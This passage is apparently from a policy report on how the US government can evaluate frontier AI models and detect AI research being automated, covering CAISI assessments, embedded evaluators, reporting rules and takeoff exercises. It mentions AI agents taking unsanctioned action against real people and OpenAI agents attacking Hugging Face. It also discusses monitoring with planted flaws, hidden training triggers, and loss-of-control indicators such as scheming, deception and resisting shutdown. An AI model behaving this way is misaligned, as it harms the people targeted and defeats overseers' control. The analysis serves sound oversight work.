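GLM-5.2 refused most of the openly malicious hacking requests it was given, but it never refused on ten tasks that asked it to build working attacks without an obviously malicious purpose. The testers didn't try removing the model's refusals, which anyone who downloads an open-weight model can do. Their biology test recorded how readily and in how much detail the model answered sensitive questions, but not whether the answers were correct, so it can't show how much GLM-5.2 would help somebody make a weapon.

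The assessment didn't include a search for behaviour hidden during training either. The testers tried 31 publicly known ways of hijacking the model, and none worked, but these are attacks by outsiders rather than by the developer. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that Chinese models' behaviour and security can differ from what they appear to be "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". The centre completed its whole assessment 22 days after the model's release, whereas Clark had told Congress that one of Anthropic's teams would need about a month just to check a model for hidden triggers.

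The test set-up also affects results. The mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends. GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score rose from 21.4% to 24% in an assessment published six days later, which doesn't explain the difference. Neither change would alter the main findings, but officials should be wary of any rule that depends on a model scoring just above or below a threshold.

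### The order to stop publishing

In June 2026, about a week after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments while they implemented the order. The Wall Street Journal's report, reprinted in Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, relies on unnamed sources. Some officials objected that the order gave a new group work the centre was already doing. OpenAI told the administration that the centre was important and should keep its power.

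The halt was not complete. The GLM-5.2 assessment was released on 17 July (CAISI, 2026). Six days later, UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST published its Key Practices for handling incidents in October, but its news list shows no model assessment newer than the one of Kimi K3.

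Both assessments appeared while officials were still implementing the order, and no more seem to have appeared after officials announced on 3 August that the framework was complete. If the official reason were correct, we would expect the opposite. One possible explanation is that the White House was willing to publish assessments of Chinese models but not American ones.

The centre also lost two directors in 2026. The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, in April, four days into the job. It did so after realising where he had worked, according to a Washington Post report relayed by MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head.

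On 8 November the Associated Press reported that the centre still had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Two former government officials said in the story, which ABC News ran as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. CNA's earlier *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* described a plan to move three senior staff there. They would answer to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Lutnick had already invited Kratsios in the spring to help manage the centre.

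### How Britain compares

ABC News puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's. Transformer puts it at $15 million by including half of a two-year, $10 million federal loan, and says the British institute has almost six times as much. Both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80–90 million.

The British institute also has more than three times the staff. It therefore has perhaps twice as much money per person, which could pay for more computing power or higher salaries.

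Britain has published more, too. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* summarizes results from two years of its tests of frontier models. In 2026 UK AISI also disclosed that agents in one of its cyber tests had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". It deserves credit for publishing this, but the incident shows that government testers can lose control of agents too. If Congress gives CAISI money for bigger tests, some of it should pay for containing the agents.

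Transformer notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. That is a bad sign for CAISI, though the companies choose what to include. CAISI has been useful to OpenAI at least once. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI said working with NIST gave it insights into two new security flaws, which OpenAI's engineers had at first thought useless to an attacker.

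The Kimi K3 test suggests that the two institutes work well together. They published results within a week of the model's launch and before the planned release of its weights. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the attack once in ten tries. The network had no active defenders, so the test shows that Kimi K3 can sometimes attack a small, weakly protected network on its own, but not that it could get into a well-defended one.

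### Who else can test?

CAISSI leads only unclassified evaluations, so other agencies have to run any test that depends on secrets. The NSA, which has its own Super Intelligence Security Center, can compare a model's attacks with techniques that outsiders don't know about. The Energy Department's laboratories design nuclear weapons, so their scientists can tell whether a model's answer about a bomb is correct. A company's testers usually can't, because much of the necessary information is classified.

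Federally funded research centres such as MITRE could check an agency's tests, as the Federation of American Scientists has proposed.

Much less is publicly known about frontier AI testing at these places than at CAISI. None of them specializes in the automation of AI research. The Energy Department's laboratories may come closest, since they have powerful computers and many scientists who use them, but running a physics simulation is quite different from training a frontier language model.

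CAISSI also relies on private partners. In October 2026 Scale AI, which builds tests for governments and companies, published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could have harmless or dangerous uses. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale tried it on about 30 frontier models, which typically got half the questions right. They usually answered even when they identified a question as possibly dangerous. The partnership gave the government a test it might not have had the staff to build alone. But Scale and the centre announced the partnership in February 2025, about 20 months before the test came out, and most companies replaced their best models in that time.

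### Pay, clearances, chips and access

Kratsios told the House science committee in July that testing experts can easily earn more at a company. He wants them to join the government for "tours of duty" and thinks the centre needs more money to attract them, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

If each expert cost $250,000 a year, including benefits and office costs, the centre's $10 million would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. The $250,000 is an invented figure, and probably too low for someone who has trained frontier models.

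Conflicts of interest make recruiting harder. Burns lost his job over his time at Anthropic, yet the centre's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, previously led alignment research at OpenAI. Barring staff from owning shares in AI companies, and new staff from assessing their former employer for a set period, would deal with much of the problem. Excluding everyone who has worked for a frontier company would leave very few candidates.

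Security clearances can delay their work further. A researcher from an AI company could start unclassified tests straight away, but might wait months for permission to read the NSA's findings on the same model.

Computing power limits what tests can find. The centre capped each PortBench task at about a million tokens, so a low score may mean only that the model reached the cap. This matters because the people the testers worry about could use many more tokens.

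Money can't solve the problem of access, however. In this assessment, the US government had deeper access to a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, than to the American ones. The centre could examine GLM-5.2's weights, but it tested the American models only through cloud services. A tester using those services can give a model almost any task but can't inspect its weights or learn how the company trained it.

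### Should Congress establish the centre in law?

CNAS and others want Congress to establish the centre in law and give it more money, special hiring authority and a lead role among agencies. A bipartisan bill from Obernolte would establish the centre in law with $20 million a year. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June. If Congress doesn't pass it before new members arrive in January, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

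A statute would make it harder for a commerce secretary to close the centre or change its purpose. People might be more willing to join if they expected it to survive the next election. But a law that only described the centre's current job would not have kept Burns in his post or prevented the halt in June. Congress would need to add rules on removing the director and publishing results.

Obernolte himself thinks the centre will need closer to $100 million a year. In June he offered an amendment for that amount but withdrew it, saying nobody yet knew exactly what the centre needed. Transformer's sources blame a House rule that capped the figure at $20 million. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported $100 million, and her party will control the House from January. The bill would only authorise the money, so Congress would still have to provide it in an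 annual spending bill.

The case for more money seems very strong. Most of the leading companies are based in the US, yet even $100 million would only slightly exceed the British institute's estimated budget. The centre probably couldn't spend ten times its present budget well in the first year, so Congress should increase it in stages.

Special hiring authority lets an agency hire faster and pay some experts more than the normal federal scale. It would help recruit researchers who would accept a pay cut but not a huge one, or who would give up on a hiring process that took six months. The government still couldn't match equity in a company about to go public, so terms of a year or two may attract more people than a slightly higher salary.

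A lead role is harder to design. The centre should lead tests of general capability and of the ability to do AI research, since no other agency is clearly responsible for them, and the NSA should keep leading tests of hacking. But a formal lead role will not give the centre much influence if officials can make the main decisions without reading its results. The centre had apparently tested one of Anthropic's models before the Commerce Department imposed export controls on them in June. Transformer reports that the centre's findings had little influence and describes the decision as a struggle among people close to the president.

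The draft Great American AI Act would also have the centre license and oversee independent auditors. This is becoming more urgent because the companies behind the September accord have promised to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech report on a White House meeting. ABC News found that the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies' compliance. If CAISSI oversaw the auditors, it could use their access to companies without hiring all of them, but it would need enough experts of its own to recognise a bad audit.

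### Closer to the White House?

A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes AI policy. The export-control episode supports this, since good test results help little if they arrive after the decision or reach the wrong person. Some supporters also hope that the president's attention will bring the centre more money.

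Critics fear that officials could alter or bury findings that embarrass the president or a favoured company. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to do the work. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a result. But the White House removed a director and halted publication while the centre was formally part of Commerce, so its current position protects it less than critics of the move might assume.

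A reasonable compromise would be to send a few of the centre's staff to brief the White House while the testers stay at NIST under a director protected by law. The testers should keep a signed copy of their original findings and send another to Congress at the same time as the White House gets the findings. An official could still ignore the results but would find it much harder to change them quietly.

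### What should the centre publish?

The arguments for keeping the NSA's benchmark secret apply to some of the centre's work too. If the centre had published PortBench's questions, for example, Z.ai could have trained GLM-5.2 on them, and the test might not have exposed the model's weakness.

But the centre can publish scores and still keep its questions private. The GLM-5.2 assessment does this, and also explains the computing limits and settings. Outside researchers can then find mistakes in the method, and smaller companies, state governments and members of Congress can learn how capable a model is without relying on its developer.

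Congress could require the centre to publish its assessment of any American frontier model within 60 days of release, with a classified annex for dangerous details. If an official blocked a report, the centre would have to tell the House and Senate science committees who blocked it and why.

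## What would let the government see AI research being automated?

Officials could test every frontier model before its release and still miss a takeoff, because companies use their best models for research before releasing them. In autumn 2026, Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, study its internal data for about eleven weeks. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The evidence included three unreleased models, which Anthropic finished training between July and October.

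Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could have called Mythos a single jump and argued that the pace was otherwise unchanged. The internal models make that argument much harder to defend.

Testing internal models earlier would help, but it wouldn't show how much of its research a company has automated, because that depends on how the company uses its models. Two companies with identical models would get the same test scores even if people chose every experiment at one and AI chose most of them at the other.

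### Interviews with developers

The cheapest way for the government to see AI research being automated is to have a small team from CAISI interview researchers at each frontier company every month about what they have handed over to AI and what they still do themselves. Researchers may notice a change before their employer has measured it. METR held about fifteen interviews at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

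But people are poor at estimating their own productivity. In informal polls and interviews, Anthropic staff who used its best internal model estimated that AI made them around 12 times as productive, on average. METR estimated that overall progress was only about twice as fast as before. Both estimates could be right, since faster staff still have to wait for experiments, but an official who heard only "12 times" would badly misjudge the pace. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey, because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

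Officials should therefore ask about specific events. "When did you last reject an experiment that an AI proposed?" is easier to answer accurately than "How much faster are you?" They could also ask for predictions and check them at the next interview.

The company could still undermine the interviews by choosing who attends or sending a lawyer with them. Officials should pick names from a staff list, interview people alone and ask different teams the same questions. For now, a company can refuse all of this.

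### Reports every 90 days

Charnock and colleagues want companies to report on their internal models' capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance every 90 days, or sooner if internal use changes significantly. Each company would publish a summary and give sensitive details privately to regulators and trusted evaluators. Charnock and colleagues prefer regular reports to a new section in each system card, because a report tied to a release could leave out research that didn't contribute to that product.

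They would start with four questions that they think would cost companies little to answer:

- Which worrying behaviours does the company watch for, and what will it do if it sees them?
- How do the abilities of its internal models differ from those of its public ones?
- What safeguards apply to the internal models?
- What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

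The answers would help officials judge safety, but wouldn't show how fast research was going. For that, Chan and colleagues want data on how companies divide research spending between people, experiments and AI workers, how fast algorithms are improving, and what is holding progress back. Companies will like sharing the spending split least, but it belongs on the short list too because it would help settle whether AI research can keep speeding itself up.

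Ninety days is a long time if progress is accelerating, so the rule about significant changes matters more than the fixed date. Charnock and colleagues accept that "significant" still needs a definition. If the company decides what counts, it can usually find a reason to wait. A numerical trigger would leave less room for argument. For example, a company could be required to report when the computing power its AI agents use for experiments has doubled since its last report.

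Charnock and colleagues also admit that outsiders can't confirm a report without access to the company. They think companies have only weak incentives to mislead, because a written record could embarrass them later. That seems too optimistic, since a company can mislead without writing anything false. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of a report that Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but less than twofold. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below twofold and said it was "plausible" that the true figure was higher than two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of Anthropic's own indicators.

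"Less than two" and "about two" describe the same estimate, but would give an official quite different ideas of how urgent the matter is. Reports should therefore give the number and its range of uncertainty.

### Measuring the handoff

In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) use "handoff" to mean the gradual delegation of AI research to AI agents. They distinguish between doing the work, reviewing it and making decisions about it. They work at Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models and would probably gain business if governments adopted their proposals, but the distinction is still useful.

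Companies have nearly finished handing the first part, writing code, to AI. By November Claude was writing more than 90% of the code merged at Anthropic. That share can't rise much further, so officials will soon learn almost nothing from tracking it. Pistillo and colleagues want CAISI to set up a task force to quickly write a standard for reporting AI's role in review and decisions. Companies would then report confidentially to the government, publish the information in state-required safety reports, or both. Independent evaluators or government assessors would check the reports.

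**Decisions about research.** Researchers have proposed a scale of automation from AL0, where AI does nothing, to AL5, where it works with full autonomy. Work that Claude "leads", which Anthropic puts at 26%, corresponds to AL4, but this average doesn't show how that work is spread across lines of research. Suppose a company has ten lines of research with ten tasks in each, and AI leads 26 of the 100 tasks. Those tasks might be spread evenly, with people leading most of the work in every line. Or AI might lead every task in two lines and six tasks elsewhere, so that people only supervise those two lines. Pistillo and colleagues would require companies to report each category of task separately and flag any line in which AI leads every task.

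They would also ask how much computing power agents can use for experiments without a person's approval, because an agent with few chips can't do much research even if it can choose any experiment.

Anthropic's monitoring software flags roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, or one to two in every thousand. People read about 50 of the flagged transcripts, which is one in every one to two million of all transcripts.

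The number doesn't show whether review is working, since most transcripts are presumably harmless. It matters more whether the dangerous ones reach a person. Pistillo and colleagues suggest planting flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, and counting how many get past both the software and the human reviewers. American airports already test their screeners in a similar way, by projecting fake weapons onto X-ray screens. Apollo has tested the monitoring software at Anthropic and OpenAI this way, but nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers.

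How quickly a company responds to flags also matters. In one incident, OpenAI's software flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began looking three minutes later, but OpenAI took another two and a half hours to stop the run. At 50 reviews a week, 5,000 flags from one incident would take almost two years to review. A company would surely add reviewers in an emergency, but a growing backlog would still be a useful warning to the government.

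**Authorisation.** Pistillo and colleagues want each company to list the decisions it reserves for people, such as starting a large training run, and to report any that an AI made anyway. Human approval alone isn't enough, because in one trial they cite, people chose the option 86% of the time when their AI agent had secretly been assigned to favour it. Companies could therefore also plant flawed proposals and report how often people reject them.

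### A sample report, and how it could mislead

Here is a quarterly report from an imaginary company. All the figures are invented.

| Measure | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the best internal model and the best public one | 3 months | 3 months |
| Research computing directed by AI | 20% | 20% |
| Code changes reviewed by people | 60% | 60% |
| Major decisions reviewed by people | 100% | 100% |
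| Serious incidents | 2 | 2 |

An official would reasonably conclude that nothing had changed. But every figure could be accurate even if the company's research had sped up enormously.

A company's internal model can stay the same number of months ahead of its released model while its lead in capability grows. If models improve by 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a three-month lead is just under 4 points. If the pace doubles, the same three months is 7.5 points. An outside evaluator could measure this by giving both models the same tests and reporting the gap in points. The evaluator should also get the date when staff first used each internal model, in case the company counts the lead from a later date.

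**Computing power.** The company should report amounts of computing power as well as percentages, and list final training runs separately, because a large run can hide growth in AI's share of the experiments. Suppose the company used 100 units in the first quarter, all on experiments, and AI directed 20 of them. In the second quarter it used 200 units, with 100 going to a final training run directed by people and 100 to experiments, of which AI directed 40. AI's share of the total is still 20%, but its share of the experiments has doubled to 40%. The company could also hide the trend by having an employee approve AI's experiments a thousand at a time and calling them human-directed. Records from the software that assigns jobs to chips would show who proposed each job and how long the approval took.

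**Code review.** People reviewed 60% of changes in both quarters, 30,000 of 50,000 in the first and 120,000 of 200,000 in the second. If the company has 200 reviewers, each with 300 hours a quarter for reviews, the average review fell from two hours to 30 minutes. Planting flaws in the code would show whether reviewers missed more as a result. If they caught 80% of the planted flaws in the first quarter and 45% in the second, review would have become much less effective even though the share of changes reviewed stayed the same.

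**Decisions.** Executives approved all 40 major decisions in both quarters. In the second, AI wrote the proposals and summarised the evidence, and the executives rejected none of the proposals. The evaluator could compare the drafts with the final decisions, and plant a few flawed proposals to see whether the executives reject them. With so few decisions, one quarter's result would be mostly luck, so the evaluator would need to combine several quarters.

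The company counted only incidents that affected outsiders. The form didn't ask for near-misses, which rose from 10 to 60. An evaluator could classify a random sample of flagged transcripts without seeing the company's labels. The company should also report what share of AI activity it monitors, because it could easily lower its incident count by monitoring less.

Most of these checks depend on records that a company wouldn't normally send to Washington. Somebody independent has to go and look at them.

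### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company, ideally with access like an employee's. Chan and colleagues compare the idea with nuclear and bank supervision. The comparison is helpful but overstates the evaluators' power, because nuclear inspectors and bank examiners work for the government and have legal authority, while AI evaluators get only the access the company agrees to give.

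Amodei promised in September 2026 to admit embedded evaluators to Anthropic, and Altman promised to match him at OpenAI. The companies have kept these promises to different degrees.

Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as a partner within a week. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 15 October 2026) said the company had started giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, which would publish its risk assessments. METR's study of the pace of research was a separate project that began earlier.

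Accenture is a questionable choice. On the day Anthropic announced the partnership, more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). One of its conditions is that an evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with the company. Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group, and Anthropic will pay for Accenture's evaluation work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. METR accepts free use of models from AI companies but no payment.

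OpenAI took longer and promised less, announcing agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models subvert attempts to control them. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing the company's alignment tests. This work is valuable, but none of the announced assessments covers how much of OpenAI's research is now done by AI.

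The assessors also have less access than employees do. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two of the four groups seem able to talk to staff, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they can talk substantively. OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

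Apollo did win some important rights. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes terms that let OpenAI remove confidential information but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can tell readers when OpenAI declines to confirm something. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but says it doesn't meet Altman's pledge, and both judgements seem right.

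Even an evaluator with excellent access may be unable to share what it finds. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports his argument that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up in AI R&D would give other developers "a roadmap".

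That is a decent reason to hide the evidence from competitors, but a weak one to hide it from the government. The White House accord doesn't require evaluators to report to any official, so an agency may have to rely on the same redacted document as everyone else. The simplest improvement would be to give a few cleared officials the unredacted version. They would also need to question the evaluators, because METR's own staff disagreed about parts of the evidence.

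### Incidents and whistleblowers

An incident report can show how much freedom a company gives its agents. Federal guidance already asks companies to voluntarily report incidents and near-misses. To help the government see AI research being automated, each report should also state what research the agents were doing, who authorised it, and how long people took to notice and stop the problem.

A company can't report what it hasn't noticed, and it may interpret "incident" narrowly. In November California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI might count very differently. Officials could compare a company's reports with victims' complaints and an evaluator's sample of the company's logs.

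Sometimes only an employee will know that a report is misleading. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders can't tell who is right. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak, and even a justified dismissal could have that effect.

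A good whistleblower law would let employees, contractors and embedded evaluators give confidential technical information to named federal officials, whatever their contracts say, and would punish companies that retaliate. It would also have to protect reports of legal conduct, because the most important case here, a company handing most of its research to AI in six months and telling nobody, may not break any law.

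Whistleblowers can be mistaken or hold a grudge, and most see only part of a company. Officials should therefore treat a tip as a reason to examine the company's records.

### Objections

**Trade secrets.** Charnock and colleagues accept that figures on computing power could reveal a company's strategy. They also worry that if one company publicly moved more chips into automated research, its rivals might hurry to do the same. A company could avoid most of these problems by reporting privately and giving an index instead of raw figures. An index that had risen from 100 to 180 since the spring would show officials the trend without revealing the number of chips. But it wouldn't show why research is speeding up or what might slow it down. Officials need that information to forecast a takeoff, but it is also what companies most want to protect. Officials could read it on the company's premises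 without taking any of it away.

**Leaks to foreign states.** A single government file on every company's progress would be an obvious target for spies, which is the best reason to collect little. The government needs to know about trends and incidents, but it doesn't need model weights or training recipes, which can stay with the companies. A rival state could still learn from leaked trends that an American company was pulling ahead.

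**Smaller firms.** Chan and colleagues would apply the strongest rules only to companies whose models are at the frontier of AI research ability or above some threshold, so most start-ups would have nothing to report. Charnock and colleagues expect most of the cost to come from setting up the system, and a company whose risks hadn't changed could mostly reaffirm its last report. But they haven't estimated the cost, and planted-flaw tests and embedded staff would add to it.

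Measures of how much AI progress is speeding up are unreliable. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, and its estimate of how much faster benchmark scores were rising still ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how it did the analysis. When it included other developers' models, it got 1.4 times instead of 1.9. Companies will also learn to do well on whatever the government measures, so evaluators should change some of the tests each quarter without warning. These problems are a strong reason not to let one number trigger a shutdown automatically, but a much weaker reason not to collect the numbers. An official who knows that progress is between slightly faster and three times as fast can at least start asking questions.

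### Bills in Congress

Several federal bills would help, though none is a complete solution. Pistillo and colleagues list these, and in November they still described them as proposals:

| Bill | Introduced or announced | Relevant provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | September 2025, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal | An Energy Department programme to test advanced AI and recommend containment plans |
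| AI Kill Switch Act | July 2026, Representatives Lieu and Moran | Emergency powers for the homeland security secretary |
| FRONTIER Act | July 2026, Representative Obernolte | Company safety frameworks, independent verifiers and emergency powers for the commerce secretary |
| Bill from Representative Whitesides | August 2026 | Monitoring of AI systems that improve themselves |

Two of the four would give a cabinet secretary emergency powers, but a secretary who can't see how far a company has automated its research would have trouble knowing when to use them. Pistillo and colleagues find that existing and proposed rules mostly don't require companies to disclose specific information about this automation. California may act first, since a state agency recommended in November that the state require companies to report their levels of automation.

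If Congress doesn't pass these bills before January, supporters should write new versions that name the measures companies must report, give evaluators a legal right to the underlying records, and require the unredacted results to go to the government.

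## How can officials plan for takeoff before it happens?

Officials may not have time to work out a response after a takeoff begins. In the earlier example with r = 2 and a first doubling of six months, the fourth and fifth software doublings together take less than four months, so a committee that began a 120-day study at the start of the fourth doubling would not report until after the fifth. Officials therefore need to settle in advance who will decide, on what evidence and under which legal powers. The administration has begun to plan for AI risks, but little of its published work is about takeoff.

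### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the group, which reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* lists Vice President Vance and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, among the members. The investor David Sacks and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside government.

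Clayton is a corporate lawyer who has chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission and served as a federal prosecutor, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* That experience prepared him well for designing an incident-reporting system, but he will need technical staff to tell him whether a company's account of its research is believable.

*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) says the Super Intelligence Force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days to produce a report, so the report is due around 12 February 2027. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* says it will cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible downsides of too much regulation. The force will also reportedly consider whether the law should require companies to report security breaches. But members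 discussed no new laws or rules at their first meeting, and officials have said that industry will take the lead in managing the risks.

At that meeting the task force commissioned a second report, from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. It will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability", according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. There was no sign of it by early December. The advisers could interpret "model control and accountability" to include automated AI research. Sacks co-chairs the council and also takes part in the task force, so the advisers are not fully independent of the people they are advising.

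Michael is building a system through which companies would warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways to bypass a model's safeguards). It would have been useful in July, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. But the system as described would not detect a company handing most of its research to AI, because that could happen without a breach.

On 3 December members of the force met the companies that had signed the White House accord and agreed on deadlines with them. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies will hire outside auditors by 31 December and have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January. An auditor who starts on 31 December will have had about six weeks inside a company when the force's report is due.

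Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complains that the task force lacks a lasting strategy authorised by Congress. She has a point, because a president can close a task force as easily as he creates one, though the charter allows this one to continue past 120 days or pass its work to an agency.

### The Pentagon's AGI committee

In the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, Congress required the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The committee must analyse how AI could develop towards AGI, what rivals are doing, and how the Pentagon should adopt and control such systems. It must report to Congress by 31 January 2027.

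Congress could ask now for the committee's membership, its meeting dates and the forecasts it is using, because a legal deadline doesn't prove that the committee has met or done good work. Congress could also ask whether any member has trained a frontier model.

The House Rules Committee (2026) posted a proposed amendment in June that would add a Pentagon cell to track progress towards AGI in China and other rival countries. This would fill a gap that DeepSeek exposed, but the cell would watch foreign laboratories, and the first takeoff may well begin in an American one. The Justice Department also has a Super Intelligence task force, which coordinates the department's investigations and litigation involving AI and is the main point of contact with Clayton's group, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*.

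### How a tabletop exercise works

In a tabletop exercise, people talk through an imaginary crisis in assigned roles. A takeoff exercise might last four hours and have a dozen players. Some would play the president's advisers, the commerce secretary and the head of CAISI, while others would play two AI companies and the Chinese government. One player might decide what the AI systems do. A control team knows what is really happening in the scenario and tells each player only what someone in that role would plausibly know.

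The exercise proceeds in rounds, called moves, each of which might represent two months:

1. The officials read that one company's agents now choose 40% of its experiments. They decide what to ask the company, and the company's players decide how much to tell them.
2. The control team works out what follows and introduces new information, known as an inject. For example, a newspaper might report that China has stolen the company's latest model.
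3. The officials have 20 minutes to decide whether to request a pause, restrict access or wait. They write down who will carry out the decision and under what legal authority.
4. After the last move, the control team reveals what was true at each stage. The players compare this with what they believed, then list the gaps they found and give each one to a named person to fix.

Writing down the legal authority is probably the most useful part of the third step, because a plan to tell a company to stop is incomplete until officials know which law allows them to do it.

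IST has run two exercises that included elements of a loss-of-control incident. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) explains that members of IST's working group thought policymakers lacked even a general awareness of the subject, and that the exercises were meant to test this. IST concluded that there was a "very real knowledge and perception gap" about the consequences of such an incident, which fits the answers to its later survey of national security practitioners. However, the report doesn't explain how IST measured the gap, and organisers who expect to find confusion may be quick to see it.

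### Do exercises change anything?

Officials can find gaps in their preparations more easily than they can close them. In July 2004, emergency officials in Louisiana rehearsed their response to Hurricane Pam, a fictional storm that flooded New Orleans. They had not finished turning the lessons into plans when Hurricane Katrina flooded the city 13 months later.

There seems to be little good evidence that AI exercises change what agencies do. Organisers could collect some cheaply by asking players the same factual questions before the exercise, the day after and six months later, and then checking whether their agencies had fixed the problems identified in the exercise. They could also give a similar group of officials an ordinary briefing to see whether the exercise taught people more than the briefing did.

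The designers' assumptions can determine whether the players' decisions look wise. Suppose officials wait six months for better evidence, starting from the fourth software doubling in the earlier example. If the control team has set r at 2, the software doubles five more times during the wait and becomes 32 times as capable. If r is 0.7, it completes less than half of one doubling. Waiting looks reckless in the first game and sensible in the second, even though the players had no control over r.

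In 2002 Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, played the enemy in a US military exercise called Millennium Challenge and sank much of the American fleet in a surprise attack. The organisers refloated the ships and later limited what he could do, because thousands of troops still needed to practise the next stage. The eventual American victory was therefore poor evidence of how a real war would go.

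About 25 tabletop exercises informed *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's takeoff scenario. Such exercises can show how people might behave in a fast takeoff, but they can't show that a fast takeoff is likely if the designers assumed one. Organisers should run the same exercise at several values of r without telling the players which value is in use, and publish the rules so sceptics can see which assumption produced the result.

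### What to watch for

Intelligence agencies have long watched for signs of an attack, such as troop movements, and planned responses to them. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues apply this method, called indications and warning, to loss of control. An indicator is a behaviour to watch for, and an indication is documented evidence that it has happened.

| Indicator | What somebody monitoring the system could look for |
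|---|---|
| Scheming | Missing reasoning steps or invented explanations |
| Manipulation | Exploiting vulnerable users, or working with other AI systems to escape controls |
| Deception | Answers that differ between tests and real use |
| Self-preservation | Hiding errors or resisting shutdown |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Strange permission requests or unexpected network connections |
| Goal misgeneralisation (learning the wrong goal in training) | Success in training followed by failure or harm in new situations |
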